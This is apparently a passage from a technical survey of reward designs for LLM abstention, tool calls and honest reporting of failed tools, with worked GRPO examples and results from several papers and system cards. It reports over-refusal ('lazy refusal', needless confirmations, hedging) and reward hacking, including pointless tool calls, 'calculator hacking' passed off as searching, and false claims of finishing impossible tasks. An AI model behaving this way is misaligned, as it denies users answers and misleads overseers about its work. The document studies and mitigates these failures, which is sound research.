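*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same ternary reward to questions where answering did lose points. It trained a model on NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries, without retrieved documents. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question and stopped learning. Larger batches avoided total abstention, but the share of correct answers still dropped early in training.

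They traced this "abstention trap" to the make-up of the groups. Most groups that affect abstention contained only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining has a positive advantage whenever its reward is even slightly above that of a wrong answer.

The KARL method uses the group of attempts at each question to estimate whether the model knows the answer. If at least one attempt is correct, KARL treats the question as solvable, and both abstentions and wrong answers earn −1. If none is correct, an abstention earns +1 and a wrong answer −1. This requires no separate labelling, and the estimate changes as the model improves.

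In GRPO, though, the new reward differs in effect from the ternary one only when a group contains correct, wrong and abstaining attempts. For example, in a group with one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the abstention's advantage is −0.58 instead of +0.30. Nothing changes in the groups that cause the trap, which probably explains why KARL's reward, used alone, left Llama-3.1-8B abstaining on 50.0% of the questions, close to the 53.6% with the ternary reward.

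The larger improvement came from training in two stages. In the first, half the data uses a binary reward, which removes the push to abstain by giving wrong answers and abstentions the same score. The other half uses KARL's reward, so that the model still abstains sometimes. In the second stage, all the data uses KARL's reward. When Gao and colleagues used only the binary reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining entirely, and the second stage could not restore abstention because no attempt abstained.

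| Training, NaturalQuestions | Llama: correct | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0% | 63.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

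*KARL* says in its introduction that Llama's wrong answers fell by 38.6%. The drop is actually 38.6 percentage points, from 55.3% to 16.7%, or about 70% in relative terms. Some over-refusal remains, since the same model answered 56.3% of the questions correctly when it had no reason to abstain.

The caution also spread to tasks outside the training data. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, Llama abstained on 28.1% after training with the ternary reward, and its correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%. With KARL, it abstained on 11.3% and solved 62.5%.

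KARL's estimate of what a model knows can count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a model gets a question right only 5% of the time, a group of 16 attempts still has a 56% chance of containing a correct answer. If it does, KARL would penalise abstention on a question that the model nearly always gets wrong. This may be one reason KARL leaves more wrong answers than the ternary reward does.

### Lazy refusal in search agents

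A search agent can refuse in one short message, while a proper search may take up to 20 steps. *To Answer or to Abstain* calls this shortcut "lazy refusal". Its basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of how long the search takes. Agents probably learn to refuse because a refusal always earns its reward, while a search can fail at any step.

Even a tiny reward for abstaining made a model refuse almost every question. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. With a fixed reward of 0.05 for abstaining, it refused 99.9% of the test questions. Without that reward, it answered 49.3% of them correctly after training, so it could have learned to answer many of the questions it refused. By the threshold rule, a reward of 0.05 should discourage only answers with less than a 5% chance of being right.

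The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain the over-refusal. The groups had 16 attempts. If 15 are wrong and one refuses, the refusal has an advantage of √15, or about +3.87. A lone correct answer among 15 wrong ones has the same advantage. The reward for refusing is 0.05, much smaller than the 1 for a correct answer, but dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the difference.

Fine-tuning on 5,000 successful searches before reinforcement learning prevented the total collapse. With a fixed abstention reward of 0.2, the fine-tuned model refused 23.9% of the questions. This result and KARL's first stage both suggest that an agent should learn the task before training rewards it for abstaining.

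The proposed method, AWA-RL, is the one that bases each question's reward for abstaining on s, the share of attempts that an earlier version of the model got right. The full formula adds an exponent:

base reward for abstaining = 1 − s^γ

The exponent γ, which the researchers call the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1. If s is 20%, lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 reduces the base reward from 0.80 to about 0.28. For a model that is still as accurate as the earlier version, this lowers the success rate above which answering beats abstaining from 50% to about 25%.

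AWA-RL also adjusts the reward for refusing when the agent refuses too often or too rarely across a batch. Suppose the estimates imply a refusal rate of 20%, but the agent refuses 60% of the time. Since 60% is halfway between 20% and 100%, the reward moves halfway from its base value to −1. A base reward of 0.28 becomes −0.36, and refusing then scores worse than a wrong answer. If the agent refuses less often than expected, the reward rises towards 1. This adjustment cannot correct an agent that already refuses every time, because all the rewards in each group would still be equal.

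These are the averages over three sets of questions for models that began with fine-tuning:

| Reward for abstaining | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 1.2% | 43.6% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 27.3% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 27.9% |

AWA-RL avoided about as many wrong answers as the fixed reward and kept 4 percentage points more correct ones. Without fine-tuning, the setting in which the fixed reward had collapsed, it answered 45.9% of questions correctly and abstained on 24.6%. The researchers picked the best of six values of γ, 0.2, using these same test sets, so results on new questions might be slightly worse.

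All three test sets consist of questions with known answers, so they measure over-refusal better than the ability to recognise an unanswerable question. One comparison method, which uses a binary reward, includes unanswerable questions in its training data. When they made up 30% of the data, a model without fine-tuning refused 52.2% of the test questions and answered only 30.5% correctly, while a fine-tuned model with the same data refused 1.8%. Song and colleagues restored appropriate refusals in mathematics with only 10% unanswerable problems, so adding unanswerable questions does not seem to transfer reliably to search as a remedy.

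### Hedging and needless questions in released models

Total collapse would be obvious before a release. A milder form could appear as hedging, discouraging replies, or unnecessary requests for permission.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model hallucinated much less than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, meaning replies with an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Staff who tried the model before release also reported that it hedged too much on factual questions and information-extraction tasks. Its "overrefusal" rate stayed about level, but that measure counts refusals of harmless requests rather than abstentions for lack of knowledge.

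Anthropic lists these changes together without attributing the discouraging tone or the hedging to honesty training. Its pilot users noticed a cooler tone alongside less flattery, which suggests the drop in flattery as another possible cause. Although some replies became more cautious, Anthropic also found a clear increase in fabricated information when it reviewed training transcripts, especially where a task lacked the information it needed. In one case, a user asked for the total price of three water heaters and wanted only a dollar figure. The model had no tools for looking up prices and made up $8,400.

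OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" in its measurements of deceptive behaviour. An agent at the order desk would do this if it asked "Would you like me to look up your order?" after the customer had asked for the order's status. In a pipeline with nobody to reply, the question stalls the task. OpenAI had already found this behaviour in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The passage that introduces the measure does not give a cause for the behaviour or connect it with honesty training.

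Some confirmations are necessary. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4 to follow a policy, which developers can adjust, on when to ask before taking a risky action on a computer. Asking too little is also a problem. In health conversations, GPT-5.4 asked for much less context than GPT-5.2 did, and OpenAI says one of the model's main weaknesses there is that it asks poorer questions when information may be missing.

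The method behind these measurements comes from *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove the final reply, and have the new model write another. A grading model then checks the new replies for particular faults. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, although one was too low by a factor of 21. Their main analysis excluded traffic from OpenAI's programming agent and from developers' own applications, so rates of needless confirmation could be quite different for agents in pipelines.

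### Measuring over-refusal

Consider two versions of the order agent, each tested on 100 questions.

| Version | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 20 | 70 | 10 |

Version B has a hallucination rate of 10%, a third of A's, but both versions are right in two-thirds of the answers they give. A would get the same results as B by answering a random third of the questions it now answers, so B is no better than A at detecting when it is likely to be wrong. Readers need accuracy and coverage as well as the hallucination rate to distinguish this from a real improvement.

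The same comparison shows that, in Gao and colleagues' experiment, the ternary reward made Qwen selective as well as very cautious. After that training, Qwen answered only 17% of the questions, but 70% of its answers were right, compared with 34% before.

A developer can measure over-refusal directly by making the model answer the questions it declined. Chen and colleagues did this by telling their model to guess. The collapse study was more thorough, forcing 256 answers to each of the 500 easy questions. At each check during training, the model's accuracy on at least 432 of those questions was reliably above the threshold for answering, so declining them was a mistake.

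For a search agent, the developer also has to read the trajectory to tell a lazy refusal from one that followed a real search. In one example from *To Answer or to Abstain*, the agent was asked about the length of the highways in a Chinese city. It searched several times, concluded that the city was Nanjing, and found the density of its highways but not their total length. It then replied that it did not have enough information. The benchmark counts this as a refusal of an answerable question, just as it would if the agent had refused without searching.

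Single scores can hide these differences. Jha and colleagues report "abstention recall", the number of abstentions divided by the total of abstentions and wrong answers, so a model that refuses everything scores 100%. Gao and colleagues use a reliability score that gives such a model zero. On that score, KARL gets 51.3 for Qwen and the ternary reward gets 26.0. If each wrong answer instead cancels one correct answer, the ternary reward gets 6.8 and KARL gets 2.1. Which method is better depends on how harmful an error is, so developers need to publish the shares of correct, wrong and declined answers and let users apply their own weights.

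## Rewards for making the tool calls a task needs

If an agent replies "I don't know" when it could have looked up a customer's order, it is being honest, but the customer still has no answer. Penalizing wrong answers encourages lookups only indirectly, by discouraging guesses. Other training objectives directly reward tool calls that a task needs or penalize calls that it doesn't.

### Three routes to the same answer

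Suppose the order agent has a second tool that searches the shop's help pages. In each of three attempts, it correctly tells the customer that order 5512 is back at the warehouse. In the first, it looks up the order and reports the record. In the second, it guesses without calling a tool. In the third, it searches the help pages for "parcel", ignores the result and guesses.

The table gives each attempt's reward, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

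| Reward | Real lookup | Guess, no call | Pointless call, then guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (0) | 1.0 (0) |
| Plus 0.1 per call | 1.1 (+0.71) | 1.0 (−1.41) | 1.1 (+0.71) |
| Minus 0.1 per call | 0.9 (−0.71) | 1.0 (+1.41) | 0.9 (−0.71) |
| Correct answer that rests on the returned data | 1 (+1.41) | 0 (−0.71) | 0 (−0.71) |

Only the last reward gives the real lookup a higher score than both other attempts. The bonus rewards the pointless call as much as the lookup, and the penalty favours the guess.

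GRPO can train an agent to guess even when looking up every order gives a higher average reward. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, each lookup has a penalty of 0.1, 80% of parcels are in transit, and lookups always work. Looking up every order then gets an average reward of 0.9, while always guessing "in transit" gets 0.8. In a group with two lookups and two guesses, if the parcel is in transit, the lookups get 0.9 and the guesses 1.0, so the lookups have an advantage of −1. For any other parcel, the lookups get 0.9 and the guesses 0, so the lookups have an advantage of +1. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so a gap of 0.1 counts as much as a gap of 0.9. Averaged over all orders, a lookup's advantage is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6.

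Without the division, the average would be +0.05, and training would favour lookups.

### Credit for each required call

The most direct remedy is to list the tools each training task requires and pay for their use. Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking with Programming Vision*, do this for a model that answers questions about images by writing code to rotate, flip or crop them. Their reward is

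total = outcome + β₁ × tool credit − β₂ × penalties

where the outcome part covers the correct answer and its format, and β₁ and β₂ are weights. If a task requires N tools, each earns up to 1/N. For an upside-down photograph with tiny text, rotating it correctly would earn 0.5 and cropping to the text up to another 0.5. The credit for a crop depends on how well it overlaps the target region, and later crops earn credit only if they improve on the best one so far. The model gets a further bonus for using exactly the required tools in the right order.

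Some tools are useful without being required, such as one that sharpens the contrast of a blurred image. To find them, the researchers compare eight attempts at the same question:

inferred bonus = max(0, accuracy with the optional tool − accuracy without it)

Successful attempts that used the tool receive the bonus only if at most one attempt succeeded without it. For example, if five of eight attempts sharpen the image and four of those are right, while the three that don't sharpen it are all wrong, each of the four correct attempts receives a bonus of 0.8. The model also gets a separate bonus whenever it uses an optional tool and answers correctly, which could reinforce a pointless call followed by a lucky guess.

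During training, the model learned to earn rewards for tool calls without doing better work. It kept cropping after it had the answer, rotated images that were already upright, and tried every rotation even when the first had corrected the image. The researchers added several penalties, including one for using more than one turn beyond the number of required tools.

In the order desk example, rewarding the agent for calling `get_order_status` with the right order number would distinguish the real lookup from the other two attempts. An agent would still earn that reward if it looked up the order, ignored the record and guessed.

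*MATCH* (2026) gives a fixed negative score when a required call is missing. It gives no credit for arguments attached to the wrong tool, because otherwise a model could earn part of the reward with a useless call. Extra calls neither raise nor lower the score.

*ToolRLA*, which trains an agent for financial advisers, prevents the same kind of partial credit by multiplying three scores:

correctness = valid tool names × share of required tools called × accuracy of arguments

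If the agent invents a tool, the tool-name score is 0, so the product is 0 no matter how good the arguments are. When the researcher added the scores instead of multiplying them, the rate of tool errors rose from 15% to 22% and task completion fell by 8 percentage points. The model had learned to offset wrong tools with well-formed arguments. The paper counts a missing required call as a tool error but gives no separate figure for it, so the effect on skipped calls is unknown.

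*ToolRLA* adds a second score, for efficiency:

efficiency = max(0, 1 − (steps taken − minimum steps) / minimum steps)

As printed, this formula cancels the penalty for skipping a call. If a task needs one lookup and the agent makes it, correctness and efficiency are both 1, for a total of 2. If the agent makes no call, correctness is 0, but efficiency is 1 − (0 − 1)/1 = 2, so the total is still 2. The paper's stated range for the efficiency score is 0 to 1, so the actual program probably caps it at 1, which would give a total of 1 for skipping the lookup and 2 for making it.

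### Judging whether the agent gathered enough

Listing the required calls is impractical for open-ended research questions, which an agent can answer through many different searches. Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, have a language model judge whether the calls in a trajectory were sufficient for the question. They split the agent into a planner, which makes the calls, and a summariser, which writes the answer, and train only the planner. Its reward is −1 for an invalid format and otherwise

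average of several yes-or-no verdicts on completeness − penalties for repeated and faulty calls

To test the judge, the researchers labelled 925 trajectories and their answers by hand as correct or incorrect. The judge's verdicts on completeness agreed with these labels 74.6% of the time, and its verdicts on the final answer agreed 65.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that completeness is the more reliable reward.

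The completeness judge compares less well with the answer judge at catching skipped calls. The paper also reports F1 scores, which combine the share of a grader's approvals that are right with the share of good trajectories it approves. If "correct" is the positive class, as is usual, those scores imply that the completeness judge rightly rejected only about 42 trajectories, while the answer judge rightly rejected about 91. At least 70% of the labels must have been "correct", so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with at least that many. The completeness judge agreed with the labels more often mainly because it approved more of the good trajectories.

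Even so, training with the completeness reward improved the agent. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Complete, normal questions | Complete, hard questions | Correct, public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| Whole agent, answer reward | 69.6% | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| Planner only, fine-tuning | 67.2% | 46.4% | 44.4% |
| Planner only, completeness reward | 82.7% | 54.5% | 51.6% |

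The first two columns use the same kind of verdict as the training reward, so they favour the last method. The public test is better evidence because it has reference answers and contains only questions that two much larger models could not answer without tools. The completeness reward raised the planner's score on this test by 7.2 percentage points over fine-tuning. The average number of turns also rose with this reward, but not with the answer reward. However, the main comparison has no planner trained alone with an answer reward, so it doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the split into two models. It also doesn't measure skipped calls.

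### Keeping a model from abandoning its tools

A model that uses a tool badly at first may stop using it before it learns how. *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), by Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, documents this in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a code interpreter. Early in training, the model's programs often failed because they did not import a needed module, used undefined variables or did not print the result. With no reward for calling the tool, the model soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text instead.

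A constant bonus for tool calls solved that problem but created another. The model made more and more calls until it ran out of context before it could submit an answer, and its accuracy fell. The team's solution is a bonus that shrinks as training proceeds:

reward = outcome + μ × tool-call bonus + format

The weight μ starts high, while the model is learning to use the interpreter, and then decays so that accuracy matters most. The curves for the three versions are good evidence that a bonus can prevent a model from abandoning a tool, but they do not show whether the model made calls on the tasks that needed them. The full method also replays the model's own past successes, so its gains of up to 3.8 and 6.1 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems cannot be credited to the bonus alone.

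*RETROAGENT* (Zhu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) penalizes an agent more for making no valid tool call than for failing. The agent plans how to make a target molecule from chemicals that are for sale. It gets a reward of 1 for a complete route, minus small deductions for long searches and faulty calls. A failed search gets −1, and an attempt with no valid call gets −1.5.

The difference in penalties matters most on hard tasks. If one attempt in four searches and fails while the other three never make a valid call, the attempt that searched gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. If all failures scored the same, the group would provide no learning signal. But any valid call avoids the heavier penalty, even a useless one. Zhu and colleagues' research questions concern other design choices, so they do not isolate the effect of the extra 0.5 on skipped tool calls.

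Their agent also has little to gain from guessing, because it builds the route through tool calls and the environment checks whether every starting chemical is for sale. An agent that handles orders can guess a parcel's status, so it needs other safeguards.

### Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1

According to OpenAI, a bug in the training of GPT-5.1 Thinking rewarded superficial use of the web tool. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. OpenAI named this "calculator hacking" and says it accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release.

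Suppose a user asks for 15% of £48. The model could work out £7.20 itself, but it enters the calculation in the browser and presents the result as if it had searched for information. A checker that looked only for a correct answer and a real call in the log would miss this deception, because both are present.

Even a small bonus for each tool call could teach an agent to make tool calls it doesn't need. With a bonus of 0.1 per call, a correct sum earns 1.1 if the agent uses one browser call and 1.0 if it answers directly. If every answer in the group is correct, the bonus is the only difference in reward, and GRPO magnifies it by dividing by the group's standard deviation.

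Williams and colleagues later applied their simulation method to GPT-5.1, using users' conversations with the previous model, GPT-5. An automated audit of GPT-5.1's replies revealed the behaviour, so OpenAI could have caught it before release.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to real use. Outside researchers could therefore have found the problem without access to OpenAI's private data.

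The behaviour also appeared in a later model, GPT-5.4, at 35.2 per 100,000 turns, or about one in 2,800. Williams and colleagues had forecast 1.7 per 100,000, their largest error for that model. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the live system. As with needless confirmations, the rate in agentic pipelines could be quite different.

### Charges for extra calls

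Rewards for tool use usually need a limit on unnecessary calls. In *Advancing SLM Tool-Use Capability using Reinforcement Learning*, Paprunia, Kharidia and Doshi (2025) found that when penalties were mild, small models made extra calls to hedge, because a redundant call could still earn a little reward. The models also filled in arbitrary values for arguments they were unsure of.

Their final reward gives 0.125 for valid formatting, up to 0.375 for the right tools and up to 0.5 for the right arguments. If the model makes more calls than expected, the scores for tools and arguments shrink in proportion:

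adjusted score = score × expected calls / calls made

If a task needs one call and the model makes three, including the right one, it earns 0.125 + 0.875/3, or about 0.42, instead of 1. Training raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 6.1% to 71.1%. The results cover accuracy and formatting but not how often the models made extra calls or skipped needed ones.

*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) charges only for calls beyond a budget B, based on the number of calls in the reference solution with some slack:

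penalty = α × max(0, calls made − B) / B

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. If the budget is two calls, the penalty is α for making four calls and zero for making one. A separate score for covering the reference calls discourages skipping. On tasks that need no tool, the model earns 1 for making no calls and 0 otherwise. At the order desk, a real lookup would be within the budget, so the penalty would not favour a guess.

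Some designs reward a model for making fewer calls even when it is already within a reasonable budget. *OTC* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines correctness and tool use in one reward, and reports up to 73.1% fewer calls with comparable accuracy on question-answering tests. A later version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, argues that excessive calls can make a model rely on tools instead of its own reasoning.

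One of the paper's measures is "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls. It can reward an agent for skipping calls. An agent that looks up 100 orders and answers all of them correctly scores 1. If it looks up only 10 and guesses "in transit" for the other 90, it gets about 82 right and scores about 8.2, despite about 18 wrong answers.

*AdaTIR* (2026), which proposes a rival method, retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with OTC and found that accuracy fell consistently, in one case by 14.2%. The rerun allowed only one call per problem to keep training stable, whereas the OTC study also discussed a limit of three. *AdaTIR* reports that its own method cut calls by 44.4% and raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on one set of competition problems. The results therefore conflict on whether penalizing tool calls lowers accuracy, though the rerun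 used a small model and a stricter call limit.

### Charging only successful attempts

In *Act Wisely*, Yan, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue against reducing tool use with a single reward that combines accuracy and a penalty for calls, because a large penalty suppresses necessary calls and a small one gets lost among differences in accuracy. Suppose a group has one correct answer after a call, one correct answer without a call, and two wrong answers without calls. A penalty of 0.1 gives the correct answers advantages of +0.89 with the call and +1.10 without it, and each wrong answer −1.00, so it barely separates the two correct attempts. But the argument fails for groups in which every answer is correct, because GRPO's normalization then gives a tiny penalty the same effect as a large one.

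Their method, HDPO, calculates two advantages. One compares the accuracy of all attempts. The other compares only the correct attempts, using an efficiency reward of

1 / (number of calls + 1)

A correct answer earns an efficiency reward of 1 with no tool calls, 0.5 with one and 0.33 with two. If fewer than two attempts are correct, the efficiency advantage is zero. The penalty for calls therefore has little effect until the model has begun to learn the task, which reduces the risk that it stops using a tool before learning to use it well. Accuracy has a weight of 1 in the update, and efficiency has a weight of 0.15.

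In the order-desk example, HDPO would be much safer than a flat penalty. In groups with two lookups and two guesses, a lookup would have an average weighted advantage of 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.15 = +0.08. But if "in transit" were right for more than about 87% of parcels, HDPO would also favour guessing.

Yan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Metis, to answer questions about images using code and search. In their main comparison, the tool-call rate was 98% after standard GRPO and 2% after HDPO. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five tests in their ablation.

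| Training | Weight on efficiency | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.5% |
| Standard GRPO | 0 | 75.4% |
| HDPO | 0.10 | 76.5% |
| HDPO | 0.15 | 77.7% |
| HDPO | 0.20 | 75.8% |

The result at 0.15 shows that a model can make far fewer calls without losing accuracy, at least when many answers are visible in the image. Yan and colleagues think accuracy declines at 0.20 because the model skips necessary calls. But the ablation doesn't report call rates for each weight, so it can't confirm this. It also doesn't test the combined reward they criticise.

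Part of the improvement in tool use may come from the fine-tuning data. The researchers reran the code in their example trajectories and discarded any trajectory whose code failed or gave inconsistent results. In some of the discarded trajectories, broken code had returned a correct output, or the agent had ignored an error and made up an answer that happened to be right. Fine-tuning on such examples would have taught the model to fabricate.

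### Deciding when a call is needed

All of these rewards depend on knowing when a call is necessary. One way to find out is to compare a model's results with and without tools. Yan and colleagues removed fine-tuning examples that the starting model consistently solved in eight attempts without tools. *ToolVision* (2026) counts correct attempts with and without tool calls before reinforcement learning, then rewards successful tool use only on questions where tool calls improved the results. *VisualToolAgent (VisTA)* (2025) gives −0.5 when the model is right without a tool but wrong with the chosen one, and 0 when it is wrong either way.

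These comparisons work well for skills such as arithmetic or reading an image, but they can count a lucky guess as knowledge. If a parcel is in transit, every guess of "in transit" is correct, so the lookup appears unnecessary. Guo and colleagues' inferred bonus has the same weakness. With four lookups and four correct guesses, the lookups receive no bonus. If the parcel was returned, all the guesses are wrong and each successful lookup receives the full bonus of 1. A developer should therefore compare results across many orders, where guessing is right 80% of the time and looking up is right every time.

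Asking a model whether it needs a tool is unreliable. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, 2026) found that models' perceived need for a tool often differed from their true need in every setting studied. Using small estimators trained on the models' internal activations led to better decisions about when to call a tool and improved task performance for most of the open-source models.

For some tasks, the developer can decide in advance which tool calls are needed. No model can know the current status of an order from training, and a shop may require a lookup before every refund, even if the answer seems obvious. Guo and colleagues create the need by rotating or flipping an image, so they know which tool will restore it. The models of the time needed such a tool. GPT-4o's score on a text-reading test fell from 83.1% to 12.9% when the researchers flipped the images vertically.

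### Tying the answer to the returned data

For a simple lookup, such as the status of order 5512, a program can check that the agent requested the order, that the database returned a record, and that the status in the answer matches that record. The rest of the answer still needs checking, because the agent could add a claim that the record doesn't support.

A developer can also make most guesses fail by changing the simulated data. Suppose the training database returns one of five statuses at random, and the grader uses that status as the correct answer. A guess is then right only 20% of the time, whether or not a pointless call comes before it, while a real lookup is always right. Even an ordinary outcome reward would favour the lookup. So would GRPO with a penalty of 0.1 per call, because guesses would score lower than lookups in 80% of the groups that contain both.

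Answers that combine several results are harder to check, because two tool results may together support a conclusion that appears in neither. A grading model would have to judge whether the conclusion follows, and its mistakes would introduce errors into the reward. When a lookup fails, it returns no data to support an answer, so an honest report of the failure earns 0, the same as a guess.

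## Rewards for admitting that a tool failed or a task cannot be done

A developer can make an honest report of a failed lookup score higher than a guess by building tasks in which failure is the right thing to report. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking, the main reasoning model in the GPT-5 family of August 2025, tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it could not complete them.

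### Breaking a task on purpose

OpenAI's previous reasoning model, o3, sometimes falsely claimed to have taken an action or finished a task. OpenAI therefore built training tasks in three settings where earlier models had done this most.

| Setting | What OpenAI broke | Equivalent at the order desk |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Left an obstacle the agent cannot remove, such as missing network access or a task far too large to finish | A refund through a payment system the agent cannot reach |
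| Tool use | Disabled a tool, such as the web browser, or made it return error codes | `get_order_status` returns an error |
| Incomplete requests | Removed something the task depends on, such as an image | "Where is my order?" with no order number |

Honesty is easier to grade when the task's designer already knows which tool is broken. Normally the grader has to work out what the agent knew and did. But if the harness has disabled a status lookup, no status in the answer can have come from it, and the grader only has to decide whether the answer admits the failure.

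Many training environments cannot distinguish an agent that admits a tool failed from one that falsely claims success. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one with about 1,000 simulated banking tasks, such as unblocking a credit card. A program runs the agent's tool calls and compares the resulting database with the correct one, but it doesn't check what the agent tells the customer. If the unblocking tool failed, the database would be the same whether the agent said "I couldn't unblock your card" or "Your card is working again."

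The new reward can make training encourage honest reports of failure that it would otherwise discourage. Suppose order 5512 is in transit and the lookup returns an error in all four attempts. Three attempts guess "in transit" and one reports the error. If only correct answers earn a reward, the guesses get 1 and the honest report gets 0, so GRPO gives the honest report an advantage of −1.73. If only an admission of failure earns a reward, the honest report has an advantage of +1.73 and each guess has −0.58.

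The designer has to make sure that the break leaves no legitimate way to do the task. If the agent could find a parcel's status on the courier's website, a grader that rewarded only an admission of failure would penalize a good answer. When a task is only partly impossible, the designer also has to tell the grader which parts of the request the break affects. For example, if a customer asks for a parcel's status and a change of address, and only the status lookup is broken, the agent should change the address and report the failed lookup. OpenAI does not publish its grading instructions or the size of the rewards.

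### gpt-5-thinking compared with o3

OpenAI tested both models on impossible coding tasks, on browsing tasks with broken tools, and on questions about scientific charts with the images removed. It counted responses as deceptive if they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. OpenAI also used AbstentionBench, a public set of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information.

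| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive responses, coding | 47% | 17% |
| Deceptive responses, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% |
| Deceptive responses, missing images | 87% | 9% |
| Recall on AbstentionBench (higher is better) | 44% | 53% |

In the coding test, the rate of deception fell for 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle.

The three largest improvements are on tests that closely resemble the training tasks. The improvement is much smaller on AbstentionBench, which comes from outside researchers. The share of cases in which the model wrongly failed to abstain fell from 56% to 47%. This suggests that the model learned to recognise broken tools and absent images better than unanswerable questions in general.

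OpenAI also looked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. A monitor model read the written reasoning of o3 and a near-final version of gpt-5-thinking, and flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On an internal dataset, OpenAI estimated that 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and that the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive cases.

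Those two estimates are not enough to calculate the true rates, because the share of correct flags depends on how common deception is in the data. For example, if the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, the true rates would be about 4.6% for o3 and 1.3% for gpt-5-thinking. The improvement would then be larger than in the raw figures.

Deception fell in every category that OpenAI measured except one. The exception was that gpt-5-thinking more often omitted citations that the system prompt required. In many of these cases, it had no relevant source to cite. Omitting a citation without comment breaks the instruction, but it is better than inventing one.

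As with the SimpleQA results, none of these figures isolates the effect of the reward, because OpenAI reports no results for a version of gpt-5-thinking trained without the impossible tasks. The new tasks probably caused much of the drop in the missing-image test, because the drop is so large and the test so closely resembles the training. Other changes could just as plausibly explain the smaller gains.

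The tests also do not show whether gpt-5-thinking gives up on tasks it could do. A model that declared every task impossible would have a deception rate near zero on the broken tasks and perfect recall on AbstentionBench. gpt-5-thinking declined only about 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, which is weak evidence that it does not behave this way. But those are factual questions, and an agent might answer them while still giving up on difficult tasks that require tools.

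### When giving up always pays

Suppose the order agent's lookup is broken in 20% of its training tasks. When the lookup works, the agent gets the answer right 60% of the time. These are the average rewards for three ways of behaving, with 1 for a correct answer or a rewarded admission and 0 for anything else:

| Behaviour | Training on broken tasks only | All tasks, any admission earns 1 | All tasks, an admission earns 1 only if the tool is broken |
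|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives up | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Tries, and admits it when the tool is broken | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Tries, and never admits failure | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

If all the training tasks are broken, an agent that gives up at once gets the same reward as one that makes the call and reports the error. If the grader rewards any admission that sounds honest, giving up at once is the best policy. The last column is the only one in which trying gets more reward than giving up at once.

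A penalty for wrong answers can again make always giving up the better strategy. If a wrong answer on a working task earns −1, an agent with a 60% success rate still averages 0.36 by trying and 0.20 by always giving up. At a 40% success rate, below the ternary reward's 50% threshold, trying averages only 0.04. A reward of −1 for giving up on a working task would lower the average for always giving up to −0.60, making trying better again.

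Even the rewards in the last column can teach an agent to give up if too many of the tasks are broken. Suppose that in each group of four attempts, two make the lookup and two give up at once. When the lookup works and both calls lead to correct answers, the attempts that made the call have an advantage of +1 and those that gave up have −1. When the lookup is broken, suppose one of the attempts that made the call reports the error and the other invents a status. The invented status earns 0 and the other three attempts earn 1, so the two attempts that made the call have an average advantage of −0.58 and those that gave up have +0.58. If more than about 63% of the groups have a broken lookup, training on balance favours giving up without a call.

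Including solvable tasks that are too hard for the model gives little protection against it learning to give up, because when every attempt in a group fails, giving up scores the same as trying and failing.

### Matched tasks that can be done

If the broken tasks had a distinctive style, the agent could learn to give up on prompts in that style without trying. Pairing each broken task with a working one that has the same request and list of tools prevents this. The only difference is in the harness, which might return the record for `get_order_status` in one version and an error in the other. The agent cannot tell from the prompt which version it has, so it has to call the tool to score well on both.

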